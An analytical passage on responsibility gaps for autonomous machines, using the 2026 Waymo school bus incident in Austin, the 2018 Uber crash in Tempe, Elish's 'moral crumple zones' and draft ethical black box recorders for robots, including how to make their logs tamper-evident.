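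People do treat responsibility as flexible, but "correcting" a care robot still means an engineer changes its software, and the daughter who wants an answer will have to get it from the engineer or the engineer's employer.

In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there isn't necessarily a responsibility gap when nobody is to blame for a harm. A gap exists only if blame is appropriate but cannot be placed on anyone, and they think this never happens. Either the harm is blameless, or it results from a failure by designers, manufacturers or regulators, who then deserve blame indirectly for what they did earlier. They see the real problem as a "control gap", which exists when a machine on the market poses a greater risk than is morally acceptable.

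The objection seems right about blame, and it directs attention to a question that evidence can help answer. Finding out whether a company knew its robot's failure rate, and whether that rate was acceptable, is easier than settling what responsibility is in general. But someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and people who live beside the machines may disagree with those who sell them. The claim that no one was to blame is also a finding, and a family should not have to accept it from the manufacturer without seeing the evidence.

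Peter Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* that those who believe in responsibility gaps need to say exactly when a gap arises and why it would be bad. He examines the fears that gaps would have bad consequences and would violate the ethics of war, and finds neither convincing. His challenge to Matthias's general argument is fair, because that argument does not say how much unpredictability excuses a maker. The challenge is weaker against gaps in accountability, because a company that cannot explain why its robot hit someone probably cannot prevent the next collision either, and that is bad whether or not anybody deserves blame.

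### Taking responsibility without fault

Some philosophers accept that there may be nobody to blame and ask whether someone should take responsibility anyway. Bernard Williams described a similar case from everyday life, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he shrugged and said that it could have happened to anyone, even though that would be true.

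In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener proposes that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, much as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. He rejects Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's earlier proposal that military commanders agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Under Kiener's proposal, a person takes on only answerability, the duty to respond to those harmed and give them an explanation, and can do so before the machine goes into service or after the accident.

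Trystan Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that the computing professionals who build autonomous systems are "morally entangled" with what those systems do, because this work is part of who they are. Their position is similar to that of a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window. The parent did not break it and may have supervised the child properly, but she should still apologise to the neighbour and help put things right.

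One objection to Kiener is that a company could appoint someone who knows nothing about the robot, such as a press officer, to take responsibility. She may have made a promise by declaring herself answerable, but the family gains very little from it. Whoever takes responsibility needs access to the evidence and the power to change the machine. Another objection is that nobody has to volunteer, and someone who is free to stay silent is not accountable in Bovens's sense. Lawmakers could require such a declaration for an operating permit, but the duty would then no longer rest on a free choice.

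The parent in Goetze's example is one of at most a few people with a close tie to the child, but hundreds of engineers may have worked on a robot, and some may have left years ago. It is unclear which of them should visit the family, or whether an apology from a junior tester would mean anything if the managers stayed away. Neither proposal satisfies the wish for punishment that Danaher describes, since the person who steps forward is assumed to have done nothing to deserve it. Both proposals are better suited to the gaps in accountability, but they depend on records, because someone who answers for a robot that keeps no log can say little about what happened.

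Matthias has since framed the problem more politically. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he connected closing the gap with tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". An incident involving a robotaxi from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, provides a real case for testing these ideas.

### A school bus in Austin

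At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and wait. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what followed, partly from video, and reported its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

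An empty Waymo robotaxi, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did the car behind it. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus had hit anyone.

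International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) places the robotaxi behind the bus. This conflicts with the NTSB's account, which is safer to rely on because the NTSB had video. In September 2026, the NTSB's page on the case still listed all aspects as under investigation and the probable cause as undetermined. Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

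Responsibility is simple for the five other vehicles, assuming each had an ordinary driver, because that driver should have stopped. To see whether the robotaxi leaves a gap in responsibility, suppose a child had run out from behind the bus and the robotaxi had struck her.

### Who decided?

According to Waymo, the car made the decision. In a letter of 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with the replies of other companies, Waymo wrote that its driving system is responsible for all real-time driving and decision-making, and that remote staff only advise it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* separates causal, moral and role responsibility. The driving system has the role of driver, and its movement would have been a cause of the imagined injury, but it cannot be morally responsible. If the car is the only decision-maker, as the letter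 suggests, then the decision was made by something that cannot be blamed for it.

The car's ability to reject advice may also have been of little use that morning. Waymo says that the system refuses unsafe suggested paths, and describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was approaching. In such a case, the sensors detect something that conflicts with the advice. But the lane beside the school bus may have been physically clear, and proceeding was wrong because of a traffic rule that applied only if the answer to the question was "yes". *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars ignore dangerous advice. That inference is reasonable, but one case cannot show how often the safeguard fails.

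The agent gave a false answer, and the car then moved. If the agent could see the lights and stop arms clearly and answered carelessly, the agent would be culpable and there would be no culpability gap. The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe what was on the agent's screen. Markey's staff ask whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether the images arrived late, but neither seems likely to explain much. The senator's worry about foreign licences concerned Waymo's staff in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan. Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its US centres at 150 milliseconds, far less than the time several cars take to pass a stationary bus. Waymo also says that it judges agents on correctness and handling time, so the agent may have had a reason to answer quickly. It is too early to conclude that the agent was to blame, and the tendency to blame the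 nearest operator should be discussed separately.

Somebody also designed the question, which asks two things at once. An agent might answer "No" because the vehicle does not look like a school bus, because its signals seem to be off, or because the picture is too poor to tell. The public findings do not show whether the agent could choose "unsure". A wrong "No" is also much more serious than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past children who are crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" delays an empty car by a minute. A designer who took this into account might require two agents to agree before the car passes, or make the car wait until the bus moves off.

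Such a designer could have foreseen that agents would sometimes give wrong answers without foreseeing this particular one. Suppose that agents wrongly clear an active school bus once in every 1,000 such questions, and that the fleet asks 200 of them each school day. The fleet would get one false clearance every five school days on average. These figures are invented because the real ones are secret. All seven companies that Markey wrote to refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo said that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, and that the cars resolve most of their questions before an agent replies. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate these operations.

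Waymo chose the design, trained and supervised the agent, and kept the cars running. It also knew about the danger by January. On 24 November 2025, an NHTSA official had asked Waymo whether it would suspend service at pick-up and drop-off times, as Austin's school district had requested after documenting 19 illegal passes. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a car in one incident the district reported stopped briefly and then set off while a pupil was crossing. The January car was still on the road at 7:55 on a school morning.

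On these facts, Matthias's premise about foresight does not hold for the company. Nobody there could have predicted the agent's "No" on East Oltorf Street, but its managers had ample warning that their cars might pass stopped school buses. Himmelreich's argument therefore applies to them better than it would to a company facing its first such incident. It is harder to say whether any one manager would have been culpable for the imagined injury. That would depend on what the manager knew about the remaining risk and why the company thought it acceptable, which Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would also want to find out.

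Waymo says that it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so it should be able to reconstruct the exchange in this incident. The NTSB published the question and the agent's answer within two months. But when Markey asked for incident-level logs, Waymo declined to include them in its letter, saying that they are confidential business information and that he might publish them. Parents in Austin therefore still can't find out why the agent answered as it did.

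### The recall and the second inquiry

On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened its first inquiry into Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses. Media reports prompted the inquiry, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo explained the passes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form the company filed on 10 December to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles.

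Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. No cases are known from before the release. Waymo detected the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September, found the cause in October, and installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

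This fault resembles Matthias's gap more closely than the January incident does. Two pieces of software that each had a sensible purpose produced a dangerous result together, and perhaps no engineer expected it. However, stopping for a school bus is a common situation with a clear legal rule, so one would expect the company to test it before every release. Waymo told Markey that it validates the system in each release cycle. The records of the August tests would show whether engineers tested long waits beside a school bus and, if they did not, who approved the test plan. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether the interaction was unforeseeable or the testing was inadequate.

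The January incident on East Oltorf Street came eight weeks after the fix. The fix addressed a car's incorrect assessment that it was in the way, and the recall form does not mention remote agents. A remote agent's wrong answer to a question can lead to the same violation, so the fix may have worked as intended and still have been unable to prevent the January incident.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. It wrote that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the software. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also try to identify what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) takes the figures as a sign that the recall may have been less effective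 than people first thought. The figures show that the violations continued, but not that the original fault survived, because wrong answers from agents or some other fault could account for part of the total, and people may have reported more incidents once they knew to look for them.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. A citation requires someone to notice a violation and issue a penalty, so having none is weaker evidence than a count of violations from the cars' logs. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one more case, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026 while children were boarding. To find out whether the causes have changed, NHTSA will need to know for each incident whether the car asked for help, what the agent replied, and whether the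 car would have waited without the reply.

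## When the nearest human takes the blame

If the robotaxi in Austin had hit a child, the remote agent who answered "No" would have been the easiest person to blame. Yet the agent had not worded the question or decided to keep the cars running at school pick-up times. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the operator closest to it takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what it did, and this protects the technology's reputation.

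In a responsibility gap, nobody meets the conditions for blame, whereas in a moral crumple zone, people blame the wrong person or give someone more than a fair share of the blame. Elish connects the two by suggesting that operators can end up filling gaps in accountability. Someone who claims that there is a gap has to show that everybody acted reasonably, while someone who claims that an operator is a crumple zone has to show what the operator could see and do, and what other people had decided beforehand.

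### Praise for the autopilot, blame for the pilot

Elish developed the idea from earlier research on aircraft. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traces the history of the autopilot from Lawrence Sperry's device, which first flew successfully in 1913. A 1916 newspaper headline claimed that a similar device made airships "foolproof". In 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic under automatic control from take-off to landing, while most of the crew played cards and read. Engineers tried to make flying safer by leaving less for people to do. But when planes crashed, attention stayed on the pilots, even though machines had taken over much of the flying.

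US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and according to Elish, courts have consistently upheld this. The advantage of the rule is that everyone knows in advance who will be held responsible, and it gives the pilot final authority over the flight. A remote agent who answers one question about a school bus has no comparable authority.

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and handed control to the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The angle became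 so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made things worse. The pilots also could not feel each other's movements on the controls. French investigators described a combination of causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

Elish describes a similar case, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

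The operators in both cases did make mistakes, and Elish does not claim they were blameless. She also does not think every automated system creates a crumple zone. She expects crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident, before much evidence is available. With the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the overdoses became public, and the press blamed the computer.

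### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo carrying Uber's experimental automated driving system hit her at 39 mph, killing her. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software used the label "other" for unknown objects.

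| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
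| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering round is no longer possible, and a one-second block on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The block ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new label | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

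The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It either treated her as standing still or predicted that, like most vehicles and bicycles, she would travel along her lane. A correct label might not have been enough either, because the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking them continuously as a pedestrian.

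Uber had built in the braking delay because it was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert her when the second began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

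When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or about 19 metres per second, and was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, so the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop even if full braking had started at once. Hard braking could still have reduced the force of the impact, but Uber had designed the system not to brake hard for that purpose alone. The longer delay was in the four seconds before the emergency, when the car had enough room to stop but the software kept predicting that Herzberg would stay out of its way.

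### The operator and the company

While the car was moving on public roads that evening, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in about the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up only about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

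Records from video services showed that Vasquez's account was streaming a television programme throughout the journey. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators reported problems, but its data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. In a later interview with WIRED, she said that she was only listening to the programme and had been checking work messages on another phone. She was not watching the road in either case, but the recordings don't establish whether she was watching the programme or checking messages. The streaming records show only what was playing, and the camera facing her recorded the direction of her gaze but not the phone.

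Uber had made that lapse more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to log unusual events. The company then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a competitor, used two people. Uber's testing division had no safety department or formal safety plan. It rarely checked footage from the cameras facing its operators, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

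Uber also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulation of 20 versions of the crash, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in that result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

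The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their overreliance on automation as contributing factors. The others were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB's purpose is to prevent accidents, so its statement of probable cause is not a verdict on fault. Still, anyone who reads only the statement's first sentence will learn of the operator's failure but not of Uber's role.

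### What the software's records added

Before the NTSB published any findings, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. News sites were replaying two clips, one of the dark road and one of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Herzberg becomes visible in the road clip only about two seconds before impact, so viewers could easily conclude that no machine or person had much time to react.

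The software's records showed that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. They are also the only source for the changing labels, the lost tracking history and the blocked braking. Without them, investigators would have known that the car failed to slow down for her, but not whether it had missed her entirely or had detected her and made a wrong prediction. The difference matters for blame because Uber's engineers had chosen to discard her earlier positions and delay the braking, and Vasquez had no control over either choice.

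The road video was misleading in another way. When police drove the same car towards the site at night, an officer could see a person in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away. That test and the tablet's data counted against Vasquez, so not all of the additional evidence shifted blame towards the company.

Almost all the evidence about the software came from Uber. Investigators could check Uber's data on the car's speed and movements against Volvo's recorders, and the two agreed. But Volvo's equipment did not record the labels that Uber's software had given Herzberg, so nobody could check those the same way.

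### Who faced charges

In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its full findings about Uber, an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash, which resolved a claim for compensation without requiring the company to explain its conduct in public.

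These outcomes partly fit Elish's concept. Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job, which makes her a weaker example of a crumple zone than the pilots of Flight 447. But prosecutors charged only her, even though several of the company's decisions had removed protections that might have saved Herzberg. Criminal law may partly explain this, because it is easier to prove that Vasquez, who was alone in the car, looked away for five seconds than to prove that a particular manager was criminally negligent in a decision involving many people. The difficulty of singling out a manager is an example of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands.

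### How people divide the blame

In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people judge such crashes. Participants read about imaginary cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, as when the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The Tempe crash was of this second type. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

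Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame supervisors because they overestimate how much a supervisor can do, in *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid*. Participants recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid, but still put most of the blame on the driver. If that result is right, telling jurors about the limits of human attention may not be enough to change whom they blame.

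Peng Liu and Yong Du, however, found in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022) that people reacted more harshly to a crash caused by automation than to a similar one caused by a human. Any bias in favour of machines therefore seems to depend on the circumstances, especially on whether a human also made a mistake. In 2025, the jury in the Benavides lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to the company.

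In 2022, Gabriel Lima and colleagues warned that an explanation from the machine might also draw blame away from its developers. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima and two colleagues reported three studies with 1,153 participants in total. The system's ability to explain itself made no difference to how much participants blamed the system, its designers or its users. This counts against the earlier warning, although people reading a short scenario may react differently from a family hearing a robot explain why it hit their mother.

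In all these experiments, the researchers told participants what had happened. After a real crash, people have to find out, and they may see a video of a distracted driver months before they see the software's records.

### Can people do this job?

Many readers of the Tempe case will feel that Vasquez deserved the blame she received. She was paid to watch the road, had completed about three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones. She was also capable of the work. Nineteen minutes before the crash, she took control within three seconds when the system signaled that it was disengaging.

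But responding to an alarm is much easier than watching for a rare failure that gives no warning. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a pointer for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in an automated system that rarely fails, because they come to rely on it, an effect known as automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same test route 73 times, so she had plenty of experience of the car driving without her help.

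In two experiments reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 40 people use a simple flight simulator in which an automatic system watched for faults. After about 20 minutes, participants who also had to steer and manage fuel became much worse at noticing the faults the system missed if its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low. They did considerably better if its reliability kept changing. When watching for faults was their only task, participants detected them very well.

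This last result suggests that people can supervise automation if they have nothing else to do, which weakens the excuse for using a phone. It also counts against Uber's decision to have one person do both the monitoring and the reporting. However, the simulator sessions lasted 30 minutes, while Uber's operators could drive for up to ten hours.

The research is a good excuse for an operator who is watching the road but notices a hazard a second too late, and a weaker one for an operator who spends a third of the journey looking elsewhere. But it also shows that looking away is predictable, and Uber had already caught other operators doing it. Vasquez can be at fault for looking away without Uber being any less at fault for relying on her alone, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided up.

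Owners of cars with partial driving automation have a better excuse than she did, because they get no three-week course and the car's marketing may encourage them to trust it. The NTSB found inattention and overreliance in two earlier crashes involving such systems, and fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise in 2024 raised the same concern. MIT Technology Review quotes Elish as advising regulators to look beyond the algorithm and consider whether a system sets its operators up to fail. For safety drivers, that means asking whether the role itself is reasonable.

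Uber changed the safety driver's role after the crash. It put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also stopped the software from delaying emergency braking.

Waymo could run a similar check for the remote agent in Michigan by showing other trained agents the same images, with the same wording and the same pressure to answer quickly. If nearly all of them recognise an active school bus, the agent probably made a careless mistake. If many of them also answer "No", the fault lies mainly with the people who designed the task.

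## What a robot's recorder must store

Waymo could run that check only if it had kept the images the agent saw, at the same quality, and the wording of the question. Someone has to decide before an accident that a machine will store such things. In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry a recorder modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people, such as the care robot in the woman's flat. They kept the word "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to use such a robot without a recorder.

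### Inside the ethical black box

The recorder collects data from the robot's sensors, its motors and the software that chooses its actions. For each motor, it can store both the commanded position and the position the motor reached, so an investigator can tell a wrong command from a faulty motor.

Data flows only from the robot to the recorder. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), a post about programming a prototype, Winfield insists that the recorder must not interfere with the robot's operation. If signals could flow back, a fault in the recorder might cause an accident, and investigators would have one more possible cause to rule out. The draft also suggests using the recorder to help the robot answer a user who asks why it just did something. The robot would have to read its own recorder to do this, which breaks the one-way rule, according to a footnote in the draft.

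The memory holds three types of record. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot and its manufacturer and gives the name and contact details of a responsible person. A single "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the other records are "robot data" records, which describe what the robot sensed and did. Every record carries the date and time and ends with a checksum, a short code that the recorder computes from the record's contents.

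When the recorder's memory is full, it overwrites the oldest records first, so it always holds the most recent period. The draft has no rule for locking the memory after an accident. If the memory holds 24 hours and the neighbour finds the woman 30 hours after her fall, the robot will already have erased the record of it.

The draft's example record, from a small wheeled robot, contains the battery level, the angles of both wheels and the readings of eight infrared sensors. Six of the sensors read 0.05, and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected", which the draft explains as turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right. An investigator can compare the stated reason with the sensor readings in the same record. Other fields can hold touch-sensor values, sound clips, camera frames, the user's commands, the robot's replies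 and the state of its Wi-Fi connection. In the care-robot case, the touch sensors might show when the robot bumped into the woman, and the Wi-Fi field would show whether the robot was connected when it should have called for help.

### What the draft leaves optional

The decision field and all the sensor and motor fields are optional, and a maker that uses the decision field may leave the reason blank. The only items a robot data record must contain are its size, the date and time, the reading of the robot's own clock and the checksum. A recorder that stored only these items every two seconds would therefore satisfy the draft.

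Makers need some freedom because robots have different sensors and motors, but the draft could have required data from all those a given robot has. Making the reason for a decision optional is easier to defend, since a learned controller may have no reason that fits into a line of text. But there is always a decision to log, because the robot either carried on or stopped. A robot that does not log its decisions cannot get beyond level 2 for accident investigators under IEEE 7001. The maker also chooses what each decision code means, so investigators need the maker's list of codes to interpret an entry like 0020.

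The checksum is also weak. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic hash, a formula that detects accidental damage, such as a failing memory cell, but doesn't protect against deliberate edits. A technician who changed "path clear" to "obstacle detected" could run the same formula on the altered record and write in the new checksum, and the record would appear intact. The draft also calls for a 64-bit hash, which takes 16 hexadecimal characters, but the field has room for only eight. That error is easy to correct, since the draft was published as version 0.1 and opened to comments. The choice of hash is more serious, because a court may need to know that a company has not altered its own robot's log.

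### Showing that nobody has changed a log

Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, which means that others can detect any later change. Most designs rely on a cryptographic hash function. It turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the recorder computes each record's fingerprint from the record and the fingerprint before it. For record 5, this gives:

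fingerprint 5 = H(record 5, fingerprint 4)

Here H is the hash function. If someone alters record 5, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A forger with full control of the memory could recompute all of them, so someone else must hold a copy of a later fingerprint. The care robot could send its newest fingerprint to an insurer every minute. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints total about 46 kilobytes a day, and the insurer learns nothing from them about what happened in the flat. After an accident, the investigator recomputes the chain from the log and compares the results with the insurer's copies. When the recorder overwrites its oldest record, it has to keep that record's fingerprint, because the investigator needs it to recompute the rest of the chain.

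A robot that is often offline can protect its log with secret keys. In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a log in which the machine seals each entry with a key, derives the next key from it and destroys the old one. Someone who breaks into the robot at 15:00 finds only the current key, so they cannot forge an entry made at 14:03. A trusted outsider holds the starting key and can use it to check the whole log.

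A tamper-evident log can contain entries that were false when the robot wrote them, because it preserves the software's errors too. A dishonest maker could also program the robot to write false entries. People can still destroy the log, although the missing records will be obvious.

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a US rule on recorders in cars, reports a vehicle-technology group's concern that an unauthorised person could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and copy or delete the data. The group, part of the engineering association IEEE, wants to lock the recorder with encrypted digital keys. This would prevent some tampering, whereas a hash chain can only reveal it afterwards.

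### How other recorders compare

The table compares the draft robot standard with recorders in aircraft and road vehicles.

| Recorder | What it stores | How often | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flight data recorder | Speed, altitude, controls, engines and autopilot settings; over 1,000 parameters on modern aircraft | About one to eight times a second for most parameters | The last 25 hours |
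| US event data recorder, present rule (Part 563) | Vehicle data such as speed, braking and throttle | Twice a second | 5 seconds before the crash |
| US event data recorder, rule phased in from September 2028 | The same | Ten times a second | 20 seconds before the crash |
| Storage system under UN Regulation 157 | Switching the automation on or off, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions | Once per event | No common UN period |
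| China's storage system (GB 44497-2024, in force since January 2026) | Similar events, plus data on the car, the automation and its surroundings around a collision | Once per event, and repeatedly around a collision | A short period around a collision |
| Draft robot standard | Sensors, motors, camera frames, commands and decisions, all optional | By default every 2 seconds for motors and short-range sensors, every 10 seconds for images | Until newer records overwrite it |

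A flight recorder covers the whole flight, while a car's event data recorder saves only a few seconds when an impact or an airbag triggers it. A care robot needs the longer recording, because hours may pass before anyone finds the person in its care. There may also be no impact to trigger a recording, for example if the person faints and the robot fails to call for help.

The US car rule shows why recording even a few more seconds can cause a dispute. NHTSA's research found that five seconds was often too short to capture important manoeuvres at intersections or when a car left the road. The new requirement raises the number of readings for each item from about 10 to about 200. Manufacturers objected that they would need larger capacitors to keep the recorder running while it saves these readings, because it first holds them in temporary memory, which loses its contents when the power fails.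 Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the requirement needed only minimal software changes and a little extra memory. NHTSA postponed the start by a year, to September 2028, and gave most manufacturers until September 2031 to fit compliant recorders in all the cars they build.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers cars that can keep to their lane without supervision but may ask the driver to take over. Their storage system is meant to show whether the human or the automated system was driving at a given moment, which is a narrower purpose than an event data recorder's. It does not have to store what the car detected. OICA, the carmakers' international association, pointed out in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that the regulation has no common rules on how long data must be available or how people can access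 and retrieve it. Some countries had asked for extra items such as location.

The UN has since adopted broader rules, which *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, dates to 24 June 2026. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, vehicles will have to record and store safety-relevant data from the automated driving system, and a UN official expects the new regulation to enter into force in January 2027. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, lists what regulators increasingly expect of such storage: a defined retention period, a standard format for retrieval and protection against tampering. Meeting these expectations would close much of the gap that the carmakers described.

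### A day in the care robot's log

Suppose the care robot has two cameras, 20 joints and a program that logs its current decision with a short reason. Each camera frame takes 307,200 bytes, as in the draft's example. For each joint, the recorder stores the commanded and actual positions in the draft's text format, which takes 32 bytes. Each decision takes 50 bytes. At one frame every ten seconds, each camera records 8,640 frames a day, so the two cameras together produce 5.3 gigabytes a day. The other figures are calculated the same way.

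| Data | At the draft's default intervals | Storage for 24 hours | At a high rate | Storage for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras | Every 10 seconds | 5.3 GB | 30 times a second | 1,593 GB |
| 20 joints | Every 2 seconds | 28 MB | 100 times a second | 5.5 GB |
| Decisions | Every 2 seconds | 2 MB | 10 times a second | 43 MB |

Images take up almost all the space. Leaving out decisions would save very little, so lack of memory cannot justify making that field optional. A maker has reason to store fewer images, but sampling them can miss the accident. If the woman's fall lasts one second and a camera stores a frame every ten seconds, the chance that it records any of the fall is only one in ten. One frame may show her standing by her chair and the next may show her on the floor with the robot beside her. Those frames would not show whether the robot knocked her over or arrived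 after she fainted.

The joint readings can also miss the event. The care robot takes 1.1 seconds to process its readings and brake to a halt, which can happen between two log entries that are two seconds apart. The log might then show the robot moving in one entry and stationary in the next, without the command that stopped it.

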